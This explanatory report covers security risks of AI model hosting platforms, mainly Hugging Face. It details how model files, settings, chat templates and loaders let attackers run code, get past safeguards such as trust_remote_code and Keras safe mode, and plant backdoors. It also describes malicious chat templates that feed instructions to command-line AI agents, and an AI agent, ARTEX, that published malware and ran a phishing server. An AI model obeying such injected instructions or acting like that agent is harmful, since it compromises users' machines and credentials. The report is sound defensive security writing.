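# Security risks of shared platforms that host and distribute AI models

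## What do AI model hosting platforms do, and who relies on them?

An AI model hosting platform is an online service that stores trained AI models and distributes copies of them. The largest is Hugging Face. Its model hub began in 2019 as a way to share two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the primary global platform for sharing models that anyone can download. Developers use it much as they use public software libraries, fetching components built by other people, often strangers, and putting them into their own products. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that one bad file, or one break-in at the platform, can affect many organisations.

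People on these platforms mostly exchange weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, which are stored in files that anyone can copy. Weights do nothing until a program reads them, assembles a working model in the computer's memory and feeds it text, images or sound.

### Four functions

A platform may store models, distribute them, process what users upload, and run models for customers. It can store and distribute a file without opening it. Processing is riskier for the platform because its own machines open files uploaded by strangers.

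Hugging Face scans every file in every repository for malware each time a publisher changes something, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. The scan can take a few minutes, and a file that shows no result may still be in the queue or may have caused an error. The platform also converts the first 5 gigabytes of a dataset to Parquet, a common table format, so that visitors can browse it as a table, according to Hugging Face's *Data Studio* documentation. A bot then tells the publisher that the converted files exist.

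Running models is a separate business from distributing them. Hugging Face sells Inference Endpoints and Inference Providers, which answer a customer's requests using a model that runs on machines the customer doesn't own. It also hosts Spaces, which are small applications that users write and publish. These services put code and data from many customers on shared equipment, so the platform has to maintain tenant isolation, the barriers that stop one customer from reaching another's data or code.

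### Open hubs, cloud catalogues and private registries

Almost anyone can publish models on an open hub such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. The Chinese company Alibaba backs ModelScope, which *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists as another channel with meaningful traffic. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, downloads them from its own library. The hubs overlap, since Hugging Face also lists Ollama among the programs that can run its models.

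Cloud catalogues are run by companies that rent out computing, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Microsoft now advertises more than 11,000 models in its catalogue, Foundry Models, though an older page of its documentation gives 1,900. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells directly, and supports them. The vast majority, however, come from partners and the community, and their providers typically validate them. A model's presence in the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft has examined it closely. For some models, the customer gets dedicated virtual machines that hold the weights. For others, Microsoft runs the model itself and the customer only sends requests.

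A closed registry is an organisation's own store of models. Staff add models they have built or approved, and the organisation's servers fetch models only from there. Outsiders cannot publish to it, though many of its models may have originally come from an open hub.

### From upload to a company's server

Hugging Face's documentation uses an Esperanto language model, EsperBERTo-small, to show where files are stored on a user's disk. Suppose a company wants to run that model on a server.

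The publisher, using the account julien-c, has created a repository, which is a folder on the platform that holds one model's files and their history. This one contains a 321-megabyte file of weights and a short README describing the model. Whenever the publisher changes a file, the platform records a new revision with a commit hash, a 40-character string computed from the contents and history. At this point the company is trusting whoever controls the publisher's account.

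The account that publishes a model is often not the developer that made it. Longpre and colleagues found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, convert and repackage other people's models. One of them, an account called lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone who uses a repackaged copy is trusting both the original developer and the intermediary, though they may have heard of only one of them.

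The publisher also chooses a serialization format, which is the way of writing a model to a file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page warns that some formats allow arbitrary code execution, meaning that opening the file can start a program that the file's author wrote. The best-known example is Pickle, the built-in format of the programming language Python. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page notes that Pickle is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries. EsperBERTo's weights are in a PyTorch file. A newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and a description of them, so it carries no program. GGUF, which people mostly use on personal computers, combines weights, settings and a chat template in one file. The template formats a conversation the way the model expects.

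To download a model, an engineer at the company names its repository in a line of code, and Hugging Face's software library fetches the files. If the engineer doesn't specify a revision, the library fetches "main", according to Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference*. "Main" is a label that moves to the newest version whenever the publisher updates the repository. If a file has changed since the last download, requesting the latest version downloads the new file and keeps the old one alongside it, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* guide. The company could therefore test one version in March and run a different one in April without anyone there deciding to switch.

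Revision pinning prevents this. The engineer gives the full 40-character hash in place of "main", so later changes to the repository have no effect. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was bad from the start, and the hash identifies the contents without proving who made them.

During the download, the company trusts the platform to send the right files. It also trusts a delivery network. According to notes in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, addresses for files larger than a few megabytes can lead to CloudFront, an Amazon service that keeps copies on servers around the world.

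The files go into a local cache, a folder on the company's machine that many programs share, including the serving programs vLLM and llama.cpp. Under Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* specification, a program that wants a file works out the commit hash, looks in the matching folder and uses the file if it is there. The lookup does not include recomputing the file's hash, so the company is trusting every person and program that can write to the cache.

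Then a serving program loads the model. If the model is stored as a pickle file, hidden code can run at this point. Some repositories also include Python code that the model needs, and the trust_remote_code setting controls whether the loading library executes it. The company depends again on the publisher, and also on the people who wrote the loading software and chose its default settings.

Finally, the server opens an endpoint, an address to which other programs send requests. The company's customers, few of whom will know that julien-c exists, are now downstream users. A downstream user is anyone who runs a model that came directly or indirectly from a platform, or a product containing such a model.

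Some of the parties are different when a model is distributed through a cloud catalogue. Hugging Face (2026) described in July how popular models are added from its hub to Microsoft's catalogue. The two companies select candidates, inspect each repository for code that would run when the model is loaded, and repair or exclude any model that depends on such code. Microsoft copies the weights from Hugging Face once, checks them against the published description and keeps them in its own storage, so the customer's server never has to contact Hugging Face. Microsoft also builds the serving software, scans it for known flaws and signs it.

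Microsoft replaces the hub, the delivery network and the local cache, but the model still uses the original publisher's weights. A customer can pin the model's version, but Microsoft still upgrades the serving software automatically. Customers usually want these upgrades because they include security patches, but accepting them means continuing to trust Microsoft after deployment.

### How many people, and how many models

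On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on the platform, and more than 200,000 companies. The platform has grown quickly. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. It also reported that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts, though a verified account is only weak evidence that a company's products depend on the site.

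Huang's dataset figure looks out of date. It matches the number Hugging Face gave for 2025, but the analyst firm theCUBE Research reported one million datasets by August 2026, twice as many.

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of these models. The best measurement comes from Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face and who had its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce the effect of automated processes, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, with 97.6% of the downloads. They then took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, which came to 2,875 different models over 265 weeks. These were about 0.15% of the models on the hub and had 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's own review attributes that 49.6% to the "top 200" models,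 which appears to confuse the 200 models selected each week with the 2,875 selected over the whole period.

Raw counts show downloads to be more concentrated. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) used the public totals of 1 October 2025 and found that 1,000 models had 77.89% of downloads and 50 publishers had 80.22%. The raw total was 45.4 billion, roughly twenty times the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues report for a period ending weeks earlier. Most of that gap must come from how downloads were counted. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a snapshot from 9 July 2026 that covers only the 3,000 most downloaded models; ten of them had 24.8% of the downloads within that group. Although the measurements differ in almost every detail, they all show that a small number of repositories get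 far more downloads than the rest.

Most of those repositories do not hold the famous chatbots. Among downloads from the 50 leading publishers where the model's size was known, 92.48% were of models with fewer than a billion parameters (roughly, the numbers in the weights). Many are text encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can search or sort it. An organisation may rely on several of these without thinking of itself as a user of AI models.

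Sixteen of the 50 publishers were individuals, and only six of those had released anything new in 2025. The most downloaded individual had barely 300 followers on the site and had published no new model for three years. An intruder who took over an account like that would reach a very large number of users, at least among those who fetch the "main" branch.

It is hard to tell how widely hosted models are used, because download counts don't measure users or deployments. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts every request for certain files, usually the small settings file config.json. This includes HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file but not its contents, so a program that only checks for updates can raise the total. Automated software tests also inflate it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose tests repeatedly download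 OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses.

Other errors make the count too low. *The ATOM Report* notes that a large deployment may register as a single download if a company copies a model once and serves it from its own machines. Microsoft's one copy of a catalogue model can likewise supply any number of customers. The public totals may also be unstable. In July 2026, users reported all-time counts that fell from one day to the next in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. *The ATOM Report* still found that download figures correlate strongly with all the other usage data available, so they are good enough for ranking models, though they are a poor guide to how many organisations a bad file would reach.

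### Three threats

The danger can come from a file that runs code, from the weights themselves, or from inside the platform.

An attacker uses an ordinary account to publish a harmful model or dataset, which the platform distributes like any other. Typically, the victim's computer runs the attacker's code when it loads the file.

Harmful weights need no such code. The files may be clean safetensors, yet the model may have a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. An attacker can upload these from an ordinary account too. They are a separate category because defenders have to look for something else. A scanner can search a file for suspicious instructions, but there is no comparable list of suspicious weights. Databases of dangerous models partly reflect this distinction. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le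 and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI's categories separate code that runs on loading from backdoors built into a model's structure. A flag records a danger in the file but does not prove that the publisher meant harm.

Platform compromise is an intrusion into the platform's own systems. An intruder with enough access could steal private models and passwords, or change a trustworthy publisher's files, in which case checking the publisher's name would not protect users. In July 2026, intruders got into part of Hugging Face's production systems by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models,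 datasets or Spaces.

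## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

To load a model, a program must read its weights and build its architecture, the arrangement of layers and calculations that the weights belong to. Some file formats include instructions for building the architecture, which the computer carries out. Others omit these instructions, so the program must get them from elsewhere, often from the same repository. In either case, the person who uploaded the model may be able to choose what code runs.

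### Pickle

Pickle saves Python objects so that a program can load them later. An object can be nearly anything in a Python program's memory, from a single number to a whole model. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order.

Most of the instructions are dull. They create a number or a piece of text, or put several things into a list. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the ones that matter for security: an instruction that finds a Python function by name and imports it, and another that calls the function with arguments taken from the file. Pickle has these because some objects are too complicated to rebuild from simple parts. The programmer who designs such an object can name a function to do the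 job, and pickle writes that name into the file. An honest file might contain something like this:

```
find the function "build_table"
take the arguments "768 columns, these numbers"
call the function with those arguments
keep the result
stop
```

The interpreter puts each result on a stack, a pile from which later instructions take their inputs. When it reaches the end of the instructions, it returns whatever is on top, which should be the finished model.

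The format doesn't limit which functions a file can name. Python includes functions that run operating-system commands, and an attacker can replace "build_table" with one of these and supply a command as its argument. The interpreter handles it the same way. The rest of the file can then build a genuine model, so loading looks normal to the user. Testing the model's answers afterwards doesn't help, because the attacker's code has already run.

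Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, and Rapid7, a security company, has found pickle model files on Hugging Face that installed remote-control software. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% still contained a pickle file in March 2025. About 21% offered only pickle, including more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. These pickle-only repositories had over 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with any pickle file had 2.1 billion, but that figure overstates the exposure because most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and download counts don't show which file a program opened.

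Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has restricted pickle by default, accepting only a short list of approved functions unless the programmer turns the restriction off. Some legitimate models need other functions. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked, 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader could not open. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, responded by turning the restriction off inside their own loading command, so anyone who uses that command loads pickle files without it.

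### What safetensors leaves out

The description at the start of a safetensors file gives the shape and position of each table of numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only has to read the description and copy the numbers. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader also rejects any file that the declared tables don't fill exactly, which prevents an attacker from adding a program at the end.

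A file that stores only weights is incomplete. It records that a table with 768 columns exists, for example, but not which calculation uses it. The loading library already has the necessary code for common architectures, but somebody has to supply it for new or unusual ones. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) notes that with every weights-only format, the user must get the architecture code separately, and if that code comes from a stranger, loading the model could again run an attacker's code.

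### Python files in the repository

Hugging Face publishes two widely used libraries for loading models: transformers, mainly for text, and diffusers, for generating images, video and audio. Each reads a settings file in the model's repository to determine which software components it needs to assemble the model. Sometimes the settings name a Python file in the same repository. According to *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), diffusers should then stop with an error, give the file's address so that the user can inspect it, and continue only if the user sets trust_remote_code to true.

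After that, the Python file can do anything the user can do. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake language model whose settings file led to a password-stealing program. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the program ran before the library read any weights. The account that published the fake model later published another that contained no weights.

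The safeguard relies on people reading code before they approve it, and on the code staying the same afterwards. Zaban and Shani found that the code could change after approval. When transformers fetches the settings file, it records the commit hash, but some of its loading routines don't use that hash when they fetch the Python file. A publisher who changed the code between the two requests could get new code onto the machine of someone who had approved the old code. The library would print a warning but still run the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

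PyTorch Hub, a loading command built into PyTorch, downloads a repository from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs its loading script. Digregorio and colleagues found no automatic scanning on PyTorch Hub. Hugging Face's datasets library could also run a Python script from a dataset's repository until version 4.0.0 removed the feature in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*.

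### Settings files

A settings file contains only text and numbers, but it can let an attacker run code if the loading library uses that text to choose which functions to call. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on three libraries that passed parts of the file to Hydra, a tool that builds Python objects from a name and some arguments. The developers expected the name of a model component, but Hydra accepted the name of any function, so an attacker could use the settings file much like a malicious pickle.

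The libraries were Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, but this did not prevent the attack. With FlexTok, an attacker could even put the text in the description at the start of the safetensors file. The safetensors loader would correctly treat it as plain text, but FlexTok would then pass it to Hydra.

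All three now check names against an approved list. The FlexTok researchers changed their code in June 2025, and Salesforce fixed Uni2TS in July. Nvidia fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2 and recorded the flaw in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-23304. By December 2025, Unit 42 had seen no attacks using these flaws, although the one in NeMo had existed since at least 2020. It also found that models on Hugging Face depend on more than a hundred Python libraries, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way, though many of those may use it safely.

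### Chat templates and hidden data

The chat template that formats a conversation is a short program in Jinja, a language web developers use to fill in pages. The serving software runs it for every request. Ordinary Jinja lets a template reach Python's own functions, but a sandboxed version blocks this access.

SGLang, a program for serving language models, used the ordinary form in its reranking feature, which sorts search results by relevance. In April 2026 CERT/CC (2026), an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760. An attacker could put Python code in the template of a GGUF file, and the server would run it when a reranking request arrived. Loading the model and testing it in a chat would therefore not have run the code. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of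 10. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two other serving programs, llama_cpp_python and vLLM, had already fixed flaws of the same kind.

Sandboxing protects the server's operating system, but a template can still add text to the conversation without the user seeing it. Düzgün found malicious templates on Hugging Face in November 2026. One made the model start each answer with a command for the user to copy and run. Another was aimed at AI agents that can use a command line, and inserted an instruction to download and run a script when a trigger phrase appeared. No code runs unless a person or an agent follows the instruction. Models in safetensors format have the same kind of template in a separate file, so changing the format of the weights doesn't remove this risk.

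An attacker can also hide a complete Windows program at the end of a GGUF file. The start of the file gives the position of every tensor (a table of weights), and the loader ignores anything after the last one, so the added program doesn't affect the model. No loader will run the program, so the attack needs another step. In the campaign that Düzgün describes, the command that the model printed would read the program out of the file and start it.

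### Flaws in the loading software

A loader can also mishandle a file that contains no instructions. *Bleeding Llama* describes such a flaw in Ollama. A GGUF file records the size of each tensor. The original loader, written in C++, compares that size with the number of bytes left in the file and stops if there are too few. Ollama's developers left out this check when they wrote their own version in Go, so a file with a false size could expose other contents of the computer's memory. This flaw lets an attacker obtain data but not run code.

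On 4 June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a more serious flaw in transformers, against which trust_remote_code offered no protection. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw to three design choices. The library copied every entry in a model's settings file into its own internal settings, including entries that only the library was supposed to set. One of these selected the software for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate words to one another. If that entry looked like a repository name, the library downloaded and ran the Python package there without warning. The developers had blocked a similar entry with a public name but missed the internal one.

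Pluto Security says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also have the optional package kernels. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the August 2025 change that introduced the vulnerable code. Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. The fix blocks the internal entries and requires trust_remote_code for any such package from outside an official collection.

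Users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine fixes, and the CVE record appeared 81 days later. Around that time, vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, roughly 23% of the total.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeated Pluto Security's estimate that vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times before the fix. Far fewer machines could have been exposed. The attack requires the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Pluto Security responds that the package is most common on machines with graphics processors, which tend to hold the most valuable credentials. That may well be right, but it concerns who was exposed and doesn't support the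 larger number. Pluto Security built a working demonstration of the attack but names no actual victim.

In July, Zaban and Shani published their work on diffusers, which has about 7 million downloads a month. Versions before 0.38.0 checked for custom code while downloading a repository, and found and ran that code in a later step. If the later step could find code that the check had missed, trust_remote_code had no effect. Three CVE records cover the ways of arranging this:

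- **CVE-2026-44827** (severity 8.8). When the user named no custom code, the loader turned Python's word for an empty value, "None", into a file name. If the repository had a Python file with that name, the loader ran it. The check didn't look for it.
- **CVE-2026-45804** (severity 7.5). The library fetched the settings file in one request and the remaining files in another, taking the newest version each time. A publisher could change the repository in between and get unchecked code onto the user's machine.
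- **CVE-2026-44513** (severity 8.8). This covers three variants. In one, the model and the custom code came from different repositories and the library checked the wrong one. In the others, the model was already in a folder on the user's disk, so the library skipped the download step and the check with it.

These differ in how useful they are to an attacker. The "None" file requires only that the user load the attacker's repository in the ordinary way. The gap between requests lasted about 0.3 seconds in local tests and existed only when the files weren't already in the cache. An attacker would struggle to target a particular person that way, but the publisher of a popular model could switch versions back and forth and reach some of the people downloading it. Pinning the revision would prevent this, because both requests would then fetch the same version. In two of the variants under CVE-2026-44513,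 the user has to name the attacker's repository as the source of the custom code. GitLab's advisory still describes the result as silent because the user never sees the usual request for permission.

Version 0.38.0 moves the check to the point where the library imports a Python file. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May.

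Protections against code execution have repeatedly covered only the loading routes their designers had in mind, so code could still run by another route. In 2025, researchers found that a crafted file could run code even through PyTorch's restricted pickle loader (CVE-2025-32434). OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another case in transformers 5.2.0, where the downloaded settings for an image-matching model called LightGlue could override the user's choice of trust_remote_code=False.

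### How safe do "safe" settings make people feel?

Digregorio and colleagues systematically compared the official loading methods of five popular machine-learning frameworks and five hubs. Some formats, including pickle and TensorFlow's SavedModel, allow code execution by design. They then examined two methods that developers promised would load complete models securely: the "safe mode" of Keras, a library for building neural networks, and Skops, a replacement for pickle that Hugging Face introduced for more traditional models. They found six flaws, all of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

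Keras describes a model's layers in JSON, a plain text format. Safe mode blocks one type of layer that can contain Python code, but a file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would import and run it (CVE-2025-1550). Version 3.9 limited imports to approved modules, most of them Keras's own. Researchers got around that limit with a model that used Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off and then load a second model (CVE-2025-9906). Until version 3.11.3, Keras also accepted safe_mode=True for files in its older HDF5 format but silently ignored it (CVE-2025-9905).

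Skops shows the user a list of unfamiliar components to approve before loading. In two of the flaws, it checked one name and then used another, so the list could look harmless (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413, both fixed in version 0.12.0). The last flaw was in a tool for writing a model's description page. If a file wasn't in the expected archive format, the tool opened it with a pickle-based loader, whatever the file's extension (CVE-2025-54886, fixed in version 0.13.0).

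When the researchers reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team declined to fix it and said it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code," the team wrote. The Keras developers fixed it anyway. The flaws lend some support to Google's position, since four of the six arose in converting JSON back into working Python objects, and a format that can describe almost any model gives an attacker many features to exploit. ONNX, a format that allows only a limited set of operations, is harder to abuse but less flexible. The developers of scikit-learn, a standard library for traditional models, recommend it only for running finished models.

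The researchers also surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models, but didn't tell them the survey was about security. Respondents saw short loading scripts that differed in one setting, rated how comfortable they would be running each, and explained any discomfort.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort, from 1 to 10 | Concerned about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
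| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

Some fall in concern is reasonable, because safe mode does block one way of running an attacker's code, but most respondents seem to have assumed it blocks them all. Four of the eight who were still worried were cybersecurity specialists, so only four of the other 44 people were worried. The PyTorch answers are also troubling, because the script loads unrestricted pickle when weights_only=False, yet nearly half of these mostly experienced users did not mention code execution.

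The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The Keras result is still too large to be due to chance. The setting's name probably contributed, because "safe mode" sounds like a guarantee, whereas "weights only" describes what the loader accepts.

### What the attacker gains

Code that runs during loading has the permissions of whoever loaded the model. Pluto Security notes that on an engineer's laptop, this usually means access to source code, datasets, and the keys for logging in to cloud accounts and other machines. On a server, passwords and access tokens are often stored in environment variables, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. According to ThreatRoundup, the program that JFrog found collected these, along with tokens for Kubernetes, software many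 companies use to manage applications across groups of machines. Stolen tokens work from anywhere until someone revokes them, so they can remain useful after the victim deletes the model and cleans the computer.

An attacker may gain more from the machine's network access than from its files. The machine can often reach databases and internal services that outsiders can't. Many companies also have automated systems that load and test new models unattended, and these may hold credentials for building and releasing the company's software. How much the attacker gets depends on how the company has set up the machine. An isolated container with no credentials and no outgoing connections would yield very little. But a server that downloads models normally needs access to Hugging Face, and JFrog's attacker used that access to send the stolen data to a repository there.

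An attacker may also use the code to change the model rather than attack the computer. Trail of Bits demonstrated a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which code in a pickle file alters the model as it loads. The organisation that loaded the model then serves the altered version to its own users, who are the attacker's real targets.

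## How do attackers get users to download a malicious model?

Anyone with a free account can publish a malicious model, but few people will find it by chance on a site that hosts 3 million other models. The attacker has to imitate something users are already looking for, or take over an address their software already downloads from.

### Look-alike pages and inflated popularity

A model's address on Hugging Face has two parts, the account name and the repository name. Only OpenAI controls the account "openai", but anyone can create a repository called "privacy-filter" under a different account. An impostor can therefore copy a model's name exactly and needs only a plausible account name. The rest of the page is easy to copy because the model card, which describes the model, is public text.

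OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation under the account Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. But the attacker changed the instructions, telling users to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux or a Mac.

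The loader printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could change what victims' computers ran by editing the command there, without touching the repository. On Windows, the attack delivered a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other machines. On Linux and Macs, it failed without an error message.

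In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". There is strong evidence that the likes were inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two patterns, either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and noun with four. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, but they averaged nearly four a second, and a simple script could have produced most of them. The fake activity exposed genuine users to the repository through the trending list.

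Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. The repositories' names referred to well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and all six contained a nearly identical loader. They were almost two weeks old when HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it.

A careful user might have noticed that the account was Open-OSS, not OpenAI. But intermediaries publish so many of the popular copies of models that an unfamiliar account is weak evidence of fraud.

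### Small models for testing servers

In September 2026 another attacker began publishing what looked like very small versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. Engineers often test a new server with a tiny model before loading a large one. They may not care how well the tiny model answers and so have little reason to check closely where it came from.

Pluto Security eventually found 31 of these repositories under seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, particularly those running the model-serving programs Xinference and GPUStack. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. When a user loaded it with trust_remote_code switched on, a script installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the server's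 processors to earn money for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

Pluto Security found the first wave of repositories through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after receiving complaints. This evidently did little to hinder the attacker, who published 19 more repositories within days and later a version that could break out of a container and take over the underlying server. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, most of the campaign's total of more than 32,000. Hugging Face had blocked it by the time Pluto Security published its findings, but a copy under another account was still available.

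An AI agent carried out a similar operation in one day. On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported that an agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had published a fake model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", after a small version of Meta's Llama. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after uploading it. The malicious code collected that machine's secrets and sent them to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. They included the agent's OpenAI key, a database password and a task list, and they showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

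Five hours after the first upload, the same account, under a new name, published "mistral-7b-utterance", which used the name of another well-known model family. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

The second fake searched for folders and databases that seem to belong to one model-serving system. If they do, the attacker may not have needed to deceive the public, because some services load any Hugging Face model a customer names, and an attacker can sign up as a customer.

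### Models without safety filters

Many users want models that don't refuse requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "uncensored", "heretic" or "abliterated", terms for models whose safety filters someone has removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Large developers rarely release such versions themselves, so there is usually no official account to download from, and users have to choose between uploaders they don't know.

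Two accounts took advantage of this in November with five GGUF models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first account, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models on the 22nd and 24th. Each file ended with a hidden Windows program called ollie, a trojan (malware concealed inside something the victim wants) that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.

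At first, nothing would have started the hidden program. On 26 November, the attacker rewrote both chat templates to make the models print the command that starts it. Anyone who had tested either model the day before would have seen normal answers. Düzgün, who discovered the campaign, found no earlier public report of an attacker hiding a program in a model file and activating the template days later.

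The second account, timdedid, published three models aimed at people who let an AI agent run commands on their computers. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the words "What is" trigger the hidden instruction. This phrase would appear in many ordinary conversations, whereas researchers usually imagine a trigger as a rare phrase that keeps the attack hidden during testing.

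When Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, all five models were still online and had 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). Ollama's library still offered one of timdedid's models that day, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed it was the same file, without downloading it, by comparing its hash with the one Düzgün had published. Each platform has to remove its own copy, and neither can delete copies that users have already downloaded.

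### Taking over a trusted name

Checking the account name protects a user from an impostor. It doesn't help if the attacker has obtained the real name.

An attacker can take over a model's address after its owner gives it up. In September 2025, Unit 42 described this attack, which it called model namespace reuse. When a Hugging Face user deleted an account, the account name became available again. Anyone could register it and create a repository with the same name as one of the old models. Software that still contained the old address would then download the new owner's files.

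An abandoned address normally produces an error, which may prompt somebody to fix the software before an attacker claims the address. Unit 42 also described a case with no such warning. When a publisher transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so software that uses the old address keeps working. If the publisher later deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and create a repository at the old address. The redirection then stops, and users receive the attacker's model instead of the original.

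Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues. Its researchers looked for listed models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered those account names and uploaded models containing remote-access code. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, they gained access to the environments running them. Google has since begun scanning for models with missing owners. The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to vulnerable addresses. None of the four campaigns of 2026 used this method, perhaps because impersonation is easier and works well enough.

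Revision pinning stops this attack, because the attacker's repository can't reproduce the original commit hash and the request fails.

An attacker can also steal a publisher's access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on the publisher's behalf. If the token has write permission, the attacker can replace files in a genuine repository, which keeps its name, download history and users. Publishers sometimes leave tokens in public code by mistake. In 2023, Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face and found more than 1,600 valid tokens, including some that would have let an attacker change Meta's Llama 2 repositories.

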